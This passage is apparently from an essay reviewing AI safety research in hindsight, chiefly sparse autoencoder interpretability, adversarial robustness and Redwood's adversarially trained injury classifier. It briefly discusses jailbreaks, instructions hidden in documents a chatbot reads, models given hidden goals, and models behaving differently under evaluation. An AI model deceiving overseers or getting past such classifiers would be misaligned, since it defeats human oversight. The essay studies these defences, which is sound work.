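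Part of this has written support. Another commenter quoted a 2016 essay in which Karnofsky said that this 10% chance was important to his decision to give AI risk such a high priority. Karnofsky wrote this years before anyone could know how the forecasts would look, and it counts against the idea that Open Philanthropy acted only on the long timelines. The same commenter had the impression that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money went to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk, but gave no grant figures.

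Karnofsky also argued that better forecasts would have led to worse grants. He recalled that the people who expected powerful AI soonest mostly wanted him to put more into technical research and less into policy, and that some wanted him to spend as fast as he could. He was glad he hadn't followed their advice. A reviewer assessing this argument would have to know what the extra technical research would have achieved, which nobody in the thread could say.

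## Interpretability: was the investment in sparse autoencoders a mistake?

Karnofsky's defence of his grants depended on what other grants would have achieved, which nobody could check. Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which took off in 2023, is easier to judge because several groups tested the method and published their results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on SAEs, also announced in March 2025 that it was giving them a lower priority and explained why. In December 2025 the team wrote that it had made serious errors along the way, though it still defends its reasons for starting.

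### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model turns each token it reads (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises layer by layer. Researchers can see these numbers, but a single position in the list, called a neuron, usually responds to several unrelated things, so a high value is hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a direction, or pattern across many neurons, for each concept, with the directions overlapping.

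If this is right, an activation should be the sum of a few directions from a very large stock, because any one passage involves only a few of the concepts a model can represent. Researchers use an SAE to look for that stock. Its encoder takes an activation x and computes a much longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero. Each entry is a feature, and each feature has its own direction. The decoder then rebuilds x as well as it can by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by the feature's value:

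z = f(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are large tables of weights, b_enc and b_dec are further constants, and f is a function that sets low values to zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature values, which discourages using many features at once. λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest features.

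*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the scale of SAE training. Its SAEs were each trained on 500 million tokens of text, using activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Each activation had 2,304 numbers, and each SAE had 73,728 features, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time.

Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should learn. After training, they collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and have another language model describe what the passages have in common. They can check the description by having a model predict from it which new passages will activate the feature. The training loss doesn't reward features for making sense to people, so researchers were betting that sparsity would make them understandable as a side effect.

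### What researchers hoped for in 2023 and 2024

The investment looked good at first. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) report that two groups trained SAEs on small language models in 2023 and found features with clear meanings, such as "Arabic text" or "citations in scientific papers". In 2024, researchers applied the method to much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and manually amplified it, which made the chatbot mention the bridge in every answer.

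Earlier work had also given researchers reason to expect something like this. Over the previous decade, they had trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read one property off a model's activations, and found that properties such as a word's part of speech were easy to recover. They didn't yet know whether anyone could recover all the information in the activations at once without knowing what to look for.

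Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that the team worked on sparse autoencoders because they might lead to an interpretable representation of any activation, which would have made much of interpretability far easier. The team was recalling this motive after disappointing results, and the paper gives no probability for the hoped-for result.

Nobody knows which concepts a language model really uses, so researchers could not check directly whether an SAE had found them. Most instead scored an SAE by how accurately it rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) pointed out that such scores are easy to improve but don't necessarily track how well anyone understands the model. They argued that SAEs, if they were a real advance, should help with some practical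 task where success is hard to fake.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the DeepMind team's own attempt at this. They chose a downstream task, one that can be described without mentioning interpretability. The task was to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including those that contain a jailbreak, wording designed to get round the model's refusals.

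The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar kinds of request. A linear probe uses every neuron, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe restricted to a few SAE features, each standing for one concept, should be less likely to do this.

The team trained its probes on 4,046 examples from one dataset of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. It attached jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests and turned some harmful-looking text into innocent requests, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent rewordings that hadn't appeared in training. The team scored each probe by AUROC (the area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect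 probe scores 1.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, and it also did well on new examples of the familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected it to beat the linear probe. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

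The team also trained a linear probe on activations that an SAE had reconstructed. Compared with a probe trained on the original activations, it scored 0.002 lower on familiar data and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered mostly for unfamiliar requests.

Smith and colleagues gave two possible explanations for this result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have struggled. Or it may be, and their SAEs had failed to learn the concepts cleanly. They had also become unsure whether an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe here at all.

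SAEs lost as detectors, but they had also helped the linear probe. While preparing the data, the team noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. The team cleaned up this and other accidental differences, which made the test fairer because the linear probe would presumably have learned them otherwise.

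The team called the result disheartening but said it wouldn't have changed direction because of this alone. Other groups had been finding similar things.

### Probing 113 datasets and steering towards 500 concepts

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. They imagined a practitioner who tries several methods on each task, picks the one that does best on validation examples, and uses it on new ones. They compared a practitioner who had five standard methods with one who also had probes built on SAE features.

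With plenty of balanced data, the second practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and got slightly worse results on average. This can happen because the method that scores best on the validation examples may have done so by luck. Since SAEs might still help in harder conditions, the researchers repeated the comparison with few examples and with imbalanced classes, and compared an SAE probe directly with a standard one on mislabelled training data. They found no average gain in any of these three conditions. On eight tasks where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, the SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

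This design comes close to applying Lakatos's condition about rivals. An SAE probe's score of 0.95 is less impressive if logistic regression scores 0.96.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection. Steering means changing a model's output, for example by adding a direction to its activations. For each of four test settings, the researchers took 500 concepts from the automatic descriptions of SAE features and tried to make two Gemma 2 models work each concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave every answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the scores is zero, so an answer that constantly mentions the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question scores zero.

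| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting (telling the model to include the concept) | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | – |
| Difference in means (average activation with the concept minus average without) | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its automatic description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
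| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The two SAE rows show that bad descriptions caused much of the trouble in detection. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the feature that best matched a concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledged that the automatic descriptions tended to be shallow, fitting individual words better than abstract ideas, and that this explained at least part of the poor performance. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, and using labelled examples to choose features didn't improve steering.

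All three studies tested SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that DeepMind had trained on its own models, and two DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, co-authored both probing studies. A defect in those SAEs would have affected all three results, in which case a reviewer can learn little more from several failures than from one. The best safeguard against this is that Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on a Llama model from Meta, using SAEs that another group had trained differently.

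### Partly random autoencoders

All these tests compared SAEs with other methods. Korznikov and colleagues compared them with SAEs that had been prevented from learning properly.

The first experiment used artificial data, so the right answer was known. Each fake activation combined about 20 of 3,200 made-up directions in a 100-dimensional space, and four kinds of SAE were trained to find those directions. In the more realistic version, some directions occurred far more often than others. All four kinds accounted for about 71% of the variance, which people would normally take as decent reconstruction. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, found 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using features that mostly don't match the directions that produced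 them.

For real activations they had no answer key, so they started each feature's decoder direction at a random value and let training move it only a limited distance. These crippled SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones:

| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability (how well descriptions predict when a feature is active; guessing scores 0.5) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
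| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts in the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The partly random directions could still change a lot during training. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows an angle of about 37 degrees, so up to 60% of its length could point somewhere that training chose. When the researchers froze the directions completely, scores on reconstruction and editing fell well below those of trained SAEs (0.58 against 0.85 on reconstruction, for one type of SAE). When they froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of features had interpretability scores above 0.7. So training does contribute something, but less than the usual scores suggest.

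Korznikov and colleagues presented their findings as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. For a reviewer of the agenda, the findings mainly weaken the positive results of 2023 and 2024. A feature's clear description and high interpretability score were weaker evidence than they seemed at the time. They suggested that the SAE had found a concept the model really used, but an SAE with largely random directions could score almost as high.

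### Were the tests fair to SAEs?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the harmful-request test had examined the wrong claim. In his view, it tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. This idea could be false of any system, however good its SAEs were, and he had never found the arguments for it very strong. Even with a perfect SAE that broke every activation into concepts people understand, with nothing missing, he would not expect a probe using a few of its features to do much better on unfamiliar data than a probe using everything.

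The reply, evidently from Nanda, was that people had hoped SAEs would do more than find things nobody had thought to look for. They had also hoped for a complete breakdown of activations into crisp concepts, which should have done better on this task. Nanda would have been content if SAEs had come close to the linear probe, but he concluded from the size of the gap that they had failed to find the right concepts. He also said the test was only one reason for the change of direction. SAEs had done badly on several other practical tasks and had many known defects, and their few successes seemed contrived or concerned only discovery. He thought convincing uses would have been much easier to find if the method were as powerful as people had hoped.

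Another commenter doubted the test for a more basic reason. An SAE computes its features from the activation and loses some information, so a probe on the features has less to work with than a probe on the activation itself. The model's representation of harm might also differ slightly from the labellers' definition. An SAE that captured the model's version would then do worse on this test, even though it might better predict what the model will do. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs help predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it is about to refuse.

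Marks also conceded that people who had valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on interpreting a model exhaustively and accurately, had good reason to be disappointed. He had come to think that this described many people, perhaps most. He himself had treated SAEs as an elaborate way of clustering activations, and he expected that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. The two men were therefore judging SAEs against different hopes. Marks said he had been unhappy with the choice of test tasks for some time but had mostly left his objections in comments on private documents, which may well be true but which outsiders can't check.

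Marks's preferred use for SAEs was removing a known concept when no labelled data isolates it. In 2024 he and his colleagues worked with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They reduced this reliance without labelled examples of gender by identifying and removing the gender-related SAE features. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks concluded that the task was easier than he had thought, but he still believed that hardly any other technique could handle the harder version of the problem. Another commenter doubted that the harder version would come up much, since anyone willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could collect the missing data instead.

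In a 2025 position paper, Peng and colleagues offered a general explanation of the mixed results. They argued that SAEs do well at discovering unknown concepts but badly at tasks like detection and steering, where people already know the concept they care about, because probes and prompts exist for that purpose.

One of their examples is a method for working out which features of news headlines attract readers. The researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, pick the features that best predict how many people engage with them, and have a language model describe those features. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and people rated them more helpful. In another case, Anthropic researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to rhyme with. A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model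 began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme, and further experiments supported this.

Errors also matter less in discovery than in detection. If an SAE feature is active on only some of the headlines about protests, a researcher can label all the headlines directly and check whether protest predicts engagement, whereas a detector with the same fault misses cases.

The distinction fits the results well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing them, and some of them also worked on the headline study. By Lakatos's standard, the distinction would earn credit by correctly predicting new results. Some existing results also need explaining. In one exercise, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden goal and other researchers tried to identify it. SAEs helped, but Marks reported that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative. Kantamneni and colleagues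 found that a simple probe could uncover faults in a dataset much as SAEs had. SAEs have rivals for discovery as well as for work on known concepts, but researchers have compared them less often for discovery. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could fully agree with them and still think the most important problems involve known concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) challenged the steering results in *Steering LLMs?*, replacing the automatic descriptions that AxBench had relied on. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts, looked for features that were active on posts with a particular tag and inactive on the rest, and kept the 50 best matches. With these features, steering scores for several forums were level with the LoRA score from AxBench and far above what Wu and colleagues had found for SAEs. They were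 still below the scores for prompting, the method most people would use.

Jørgensen and Hansen rightly call their paper a partial rebuttal. They selected features that matched a tag well and showed signs of being steerable, while AxBench took its concepts from existing descriptions without checking for either. Their result shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that a user who wants a particular concept will find a feature for it. Their comparison with LoRA is also indirect, because they used the LoRA score that AxBench reported for other concepts. Prompting did better on their tags than on AxBench's concepts, possibly because the tags were simpler, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. They also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, although Wu and colleagues describe choosing one for each concept.

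Jørgensen and Hansen see SAE steering as useful in research, where it can confirm that a feature has the meaning people gave it. They don't recommend it for products, and they call it "an exercise in controlled damage" to the model. Confirming a feature's meaning is a more modest use than controlling a model, but it makes the bad descriptions in AxBench look like a large part of the original failure.

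### What a reviewer could have said in 2024

Someone judging SAEs in late 2024 would have found a few practical successes. Besides the work on biographies, one study had used SAE features to stop a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for search patterns) in its code, and another had found unwanted features in a model trained to predict people's preferences. Kantamneni and colleagues call these results promising, but each study covered a single example, and some compared SAEs with alternatives more rigorously than others.

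Much less had been published on the other side. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for studies in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task and found only two, both from 2024. Chaudhary and Geiger found that SAE features were worse than ordinary neurons at separating different facts about places. Farrell, Lau and Conmy found that simpler methods worked better than SAEs at making a model forget knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Several studies of steering from the same year had mixed results, and others found defects in the features themselves.

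Some of the evidence was older. One participant in a 2023 research training programme recalled, in the discussion of the DeepMind post, that his group had found that difference in means worked very well for both classification and steering. The group published this only as a figure in a larger paper and hadn't tested SAEs, which were just appearing. Two years later, difference in means beat SAEs on both parts of AxBench. Korznikov and colleagues add that mathematicians studying how to break data into sparse parts had shown before 2016 that the solution can be very hard to compute and that, without strong enough assumptions, there may be no unique solution.

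Knowing the outcome makes these results look like clearer warnings than they were. Worst-case results often have little bearing on practice, and in the easier version of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, where every direction was equally common, one type of SAE found 99.9% of them. A reviewer in 2024 would also have had to weigh the two negative studies against the successes, and I don't think a fair one could have called the agenda a failure. They could have said that the shortage of negative results was weak evidence that SAEs worked well, because almost nobody had compared them with strong alternatives.

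By the spring of 2025 the same reviewer would have had the studies of probing and steering, and would probably have agreed with DeepMind. By mid-2026 the answer depended on the task. SAEs still did worse than linear probes at detecting a known concept and worse than prompting at steering, though with well-chosen features the steering gap was much smaller than in 2025. They were a credible tool for finding things nobody had thought to look for, but the scores that first made them look successful were now in doubt.

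### DeepMind's verdict on itself

In its December 2025 account, Google DeepMind wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" and that its progress was much slower than it could have been. It blamed its use of the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity to measure progress, which is a more specific criticism than "it was a mistake from the start". In the first six months after the 2023 Anthropic paper that popularised SAEs, the team felt it had learned little about whether SAEs would give an interpretable picture of activations. It had found designs with lower reconstruction error, but nobody knew what a lower error meant for what SAEs could do. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was highly unrealistic.

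The team now recommends proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a goal researchers can't yet test directly. One such goal is checking whether future models behave differently when they know they are being evaluated. The team said it had learned far more from proxy tasks, including the harmful-request test, and doubted that it could have reached a confident decision about SAEs without them.

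The choice of problem is the most defensible part of the investment. If SAEs had delivered a complete and accurate list of the concepts in a model, researchers could have looked directly for signs of deception or hidden goals. Marks thought approximate lists were useful but doubted that completeness would add much. The DeepMind team still called interpreting the concepts in activations a crucial problem when it cut back on SAEs.

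It is harder to say whether the team judged its odds of success fairly, because it published no estimate. The case for starting rested on the success of probes, a plausible theory of how models store concepts, and recognisable features found in small models. There was no comparable evidence that the method couldn't work. That made a year of serious effort by one team a reasonable bet.

It is more doubtful that the investment was the right size. In March 2025 Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. They thought this investment was most justified by the hope that SAEs could transform everything else in interpretability, so the right size again depends on the odds. Dozens of researchers may have been too few if that hope had a 20% chance of coming true, and far too many if it had a 1% chance. Smith and colleagues also gave no figures for how many people or how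 much money the field had put in. Their criticism is plausible, especially of the many papers that competed to improve reconstruction, but neither post contains enough to show that the field should have known better at the time.

DeepMind responded well, and fairly quickly, to negative results on SAEs. Farrell, Lau and Conmy reported their result on forgetting in October 2024, and the DeepMind team, which included Arthur Conmy, announced its change of priorities about five months later. It said it might return to SAEs if researchers made progress on their main defects, and it described work it still thought worth doing, such as finding out why SAEs fail on practical tasks. The team's failure came earlier, when it spent months on measurements that could hardly have produced negative results.

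The evidence available at the time does count against that part of the work. Other people were already testing SAEs on practical tasks in 2024. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, so a laboratory like DeepMind could have run a similar check much earlier. The team knew it had no correct answers to check its results against, which was why it wanted another kind of test.

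But proxy tasks might not have led DeepMind to a better decision sooner. DeepMind itself warns that researchers who optimise too hard for a proxy can end up fitting its quirks, and a task is only as informative as the methods they compare on it. The biography task was an obvious candidate in 2024. SAEs did well on it, and researchers only later found that deleting gendered words also worked. A team relying on that task would have had a reason to invest more in SAEs.

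## Robustness: did research on adversarial examples aim at the wrong target?

Unlike researchers on sparse autoencoders, researchers on adversarial examples had a good measure of success from the mid-2010s. It was so clear and easy to use that dozens of teams competed to improve their scores on it. In 2018, a group that included one of the measure's inventors warned that a better score might not make any real system safer.

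### The bounded-change setting

A classifier reads an image as a list of numbers x, one for each colour value of each pixel, and predicts a label. In the standard setting, an attacker may add any change δ to this list as long as its size stays within a small bound ε:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a whole list of changes as one number. One common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. Another is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

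The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs, each showing one of ten things, such as a cat or a ship. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually set ε to 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm, so the attacker may change every value in the image by up to 8. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly no matter which permitted change the attacker makes.

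The best-known defence is adversarial training. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its objective as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, y is the correct label, E is the average over the training data, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner part picks the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to make that worst loss small on average. In practice, researchers replace each training image with the highest-loss version they can find and then train as usual.

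It wasn't obvious that training on the worst version of each input would work, since the worst version changes whenever the weights do. Madry and colleagues pointed to Danskin's theorem, which implies that if the loss is smooth enough, a training step on the worst version also reduces the worst-case loss. In their experiments, that loss fell consistently.

Researchers liked this setting partly because a tiny change never turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so they know the right label for every altered image without asking anyone. They can also compare results directly by using the same pictures and the same limit, ε, on the size of the change. That limit is precise enough for proofs, and some defences come with a mathematical guarantee that no permitted change can alter the model's answer for a given image.

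### Scores, and defences that failed

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for models of this kind, lists a 2019 model with a robust accuracy of 59.53%, although it gets about 90% of unaltered images right. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, an unofficial list, gives 66.1% for a 2021 model and 71.1% for the better of two from 2023. That list has only three entries, so the real record in 2026 may well be higher. On these figures, robust accuracy rose about 12 percentage points in four years on tiny pictures with ten possible labels, and the 2023 model still failed on nearly three images in ten.

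These scores are more trustworthy than most of the early ones. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard and infeasible for large networks, so researchers estimate it by attacking their own models. A weak attack misses errors and makes the defence look better than it is. By mid-2018, three papers by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, one of them with Anish Athalye, had together shown that 18 published defences were less robust than their inventors had reported.

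Some inventors of defences could have suspected from their own results that their evaluations were flawed. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, described a pattern they named hardness inversion, in which a defence appears to hold up better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. A stronger attacker can do anything a weaker one can, so such a result means the stronger attack did not search well enough.

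The field took rigorous evaluation seriously. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) set out principles for it. RobustBench tests every model with the same battery of attacks, which had already lowered almost all the published robustness figures it was tried on. Its maintainers also invite outsiders to test entries with attacks designed for a particular model, in case developers tune their defences to the standard battery.

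### The objection of 2018

Better evaluation can't help if even a perfect score would have little practical value. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers proposing defences on security grounds used roughly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image and may change it slightly. They then looked for a real product, service or system where an attacker would have to make a change nobody could notice, and didn't find a convincing one.

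The most popular example in the literature was a stop sign, subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues made similar arguments about other examples. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match need to get past an automatic copyright check, but their viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a border round the picture. A spammer composes an image from scratch to deliver the advertisement.

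"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) proposed sorting attackers by the constraints they face. Some must keep the content recognisable, some must avoid looking suspicious to a person nearby, some must deliver a payload such as working malware, and some can submit anything they like. Most of the field had prepared for the most restricted attacker, whose changes must be undetectable.

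Many defences also made a trade-off that increased the number of mistakes on ordinary, unaltered images. An attacker who submitted such images until the model misclassified one would therefore do better against the defended model than against the original.

Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defence for images of handwritten digits to show how little its protection might carry over to other kinds of changes. Nobody had broken the defence under its own rules, but when they allowed any change that left the digit readable, the model's robust accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder kind of change that required no knowledge of the model produced an error after a median of six tries.

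One of the critics was Ian Goodfellow. In 2014 he, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed measuring a model's errors on inputs changed within a small bound. According to Gilmer and colleagues, they meant this as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would work for other problems too. By 2018 the best solutions came from training directly on the measure, and these solutions didn't seem to work against other kinds of attack.

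The paper records that Goodfellow disagreed with parts of it. He thought that a standard test set doesn't represent the conditions a deployed model will face, and that researchers should weigh accuracy with and without an attacker by how often they expect one. In one comparison he used, a defended model was worth choosing only if an attacker was present at least 7.1% of the time. He also defended research on small changes to inputs as basic science that might later have consequences for security.

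This paper is close to the best evidence that the problem was foreseeable. It dates from July 2018, so hindsight can't have shaped it. Early critics can be right by luck, but this objection was unusually specific and came with an experiment, and its authors had no obvious reason to talk the field down.

Gilmer and colleagues predicted only part of what went wrong. They correctly expected that evaluation would remain difficult and that claims would keep being overturned. But their main argument was that success on the field's standard problem would do little for security. The field's low robust accuracy doesn't confirm that argument, which would be just as true if somebody had reached 95% the following year. A critic today who cites both the low scores and the 2018 paper is making two separate complaints, and only the one based on the paper is about whether the research aimed at the wrong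 target.

They explicitly exempted work with motives other than security, such as understanding how networks differ from people, and most of the early research had no security motive. They asked defence researchers either to model a realistic attacker or to give another reason for studying small changes.

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Aleksander Madry, gave security as only one reason to study defences. Another was that small changes to an input can reduce a model with superhuman accuracy to guessing but affect people far less, which suggests that models and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways. On this view, robustness measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy does not.

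The security case didn't improve much. *Ares* (2022), a framework for simulating attackers and defenders, reports that machine learning practitioners still found the usual threat model unmotivating. Most of the organisations in a survey it cites had heard of adversarial examples, but one respondent said the subject "looks futuristic". The *Ares* team was promoting an alternative, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion fits what Gilmer and colleagues had found.

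### The field's own verdict in 2025

Attackers with realistic aims did appear, but they targeted chatbots. Since about 2022, a large part of the field has moved from image classifiers to large language models (LLMs), where people try to get harmful answers out of a model or hide instructions in the documents it reads. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, who had helped to overturn many defences, assessed both periods in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025).

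They judged that even the toy problem of small changes remained largely unsolved after a decade, and that many evaluations of defences still lacked rigour. They also argued that the problems with language models are worse. With images, everybody agrees on what counts as an error and how far the attacker may go. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, so researchers ask another language model to judge. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it's useless. There is also no natural limit on what an attacker may type. Automated searches reliably beat people at attacking image classifiers but do worse than skilled people at attacking language models, so a defender can't be sure of having seen the strongest attacks. Companies often change their models without announcing it, so results may be impossible to reproduce a month later.

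One could read this as researchers regretting that they took Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 advice. Rando and colleagues want researchers seeking scientific understanding to return to narrow, formal sub-problems, with the bounded-change setting as the model. They argue that if researchers can't make progress on carefully limited problems, they have little hope with vague ones. They agree with Gilmer and colleagues that researchers should state in their papers whether they are studying a real vulnerability or trying to understand something, and that readers should judge the papers accordingly.

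They also discuss the opposite view, that the difficulty is a good sign because researchers have finally stopped solving toy problems. Defenders of that view can say the old setting had done its job, since it was hard enough to drive progress and robustness in it was necessary for robustness in the real world. The claim about necessity is true in a narrow sense, because a change too small to notice leaves the content intact, so a model that withstands every content-preserving change must withstand the small ones too. But removing one kind of weakness doesn't make an attacker's job harder if kinds that are easier to exploit remain, as they did in the digit experiment.

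The better argument for the bounded-change years is that they taught researchers how to test a defence honestly. Carlini and Wagner could show that a defence had failed because its inventors had claimed a specific level of robustness within a specific bound. Researchers learned to design an attack for each defence and to distrust figures that come from weak attacks. Rando and colleagues apply these habits to language models and find that inventors have again overestimated some defences. Researchers have also reused techniques from the bounded-change work in other fields. It's hard to imagine the lesson about testing emerging as clearly where people couldn't agree on whether an attack had worked.

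Researchers learned to evaluate defences partly by publishing many that didn't work, and the effort spent on those failures has to be weighed against the benefit. Eighteen failures by 2018 were probably enough to teach the lesson. People still publish weak evaluations in 2025, which suggests either that researchers are slow to learn it or that newcomers can ignore it in a more forgiving setting.

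The title of Rando and colleagues' paper suggests that they may also be too pessimistic about language models. They accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack than older ones, but they argue that in the worst case, a determined attack still gets harmful output from most models, and that there is no reliable way to tell how much has changed.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, set out to do without the small bound. It wanted to know whether adversarial training could make a system so reliable that it never did one particular bad thing. It was worried about future AI systems for which a single failure could be catastrophic, so a low average error rate wouldn't be enough.

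The project used a new injury to a fictional character as a deliberately simple stand-in for catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a fan-fiction story and wrote one more. A second model, the classifier, checked each proposed sentence and blocked those it flagged as adding an injury. In the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (AXRP, 2022), Ziegler, the project's lead author, said the hope was to train the system so that it never failed this way, whatever input it received.

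In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on 166,210 labelled story snippets, then ran three rounds of attack and retraining. Contractors first wrote injurious snippets that the classifier wrongly accepted, which gave 1,492 training examples. Another language model paraphrased these to produce 12,514 more. Finally, contractors used a tool that helped them rewrite snippets until they fooled the classifier, which added 4,904.

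The researchers also set the classifier to block any snippet it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury. This very cautious threshold rejected around a quarter of harmless snippets, but that hardly mattered because the generator could try again, and human raters liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
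| Time for a contractor to find a failure, using the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time for a contractor to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injurious snippets missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The time roughly doubled, and the error rate on ordinary text didn't change. There were only two misses in either case, so the test was too small to detect a modest improvement.

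In its first public summary, Redwood presented this as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of AI systems that hide their aims. One reader soon asked whether the project had worked at all, since he had hoped for a gain of many orders of magnitude and a person could still find a failure in under an hour. Ziegler answered that he too had hoped for more, but that the classifier was quite robust compared with ordinary models.

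In September 2022, about four months after the paper, Ziegler posted *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* under the name dmz. In it, the team acknowledged that the tone of its first announcement had been too positive and said it regretted the misleading impression. The team had wanted a system that, as far as it could tell, never produced an injurious sentence, and it had fallen well short. After the paper came out, a colleague took about 40 minutes to construct an example with an unmistakable and gruesome death, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious.

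The follow-up also cast doubt on the doubling. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, the classifier labelled over 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted snippets harmless, though most snippets of this kind were injurious, so it had not really learned from them. The team suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier recognising its attackers' writing style and flagging it more readily, without becoming more reliable elsewhere.

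Ziegler and his colleagues didn't think the failure showed that adversarial training can't work, because their own choices could explain the result. They had rewarded contractors for fooling the classifier as thoroughly as possible, so the contractors wrote borderline cases, and the training set contained few of the flagrant ones that mattered most. The team had updated the model only once during the final round of attacks. And on their task, a small model could fail because it misunderstood a story, which is a different problem from a capable system choosing to do harm.

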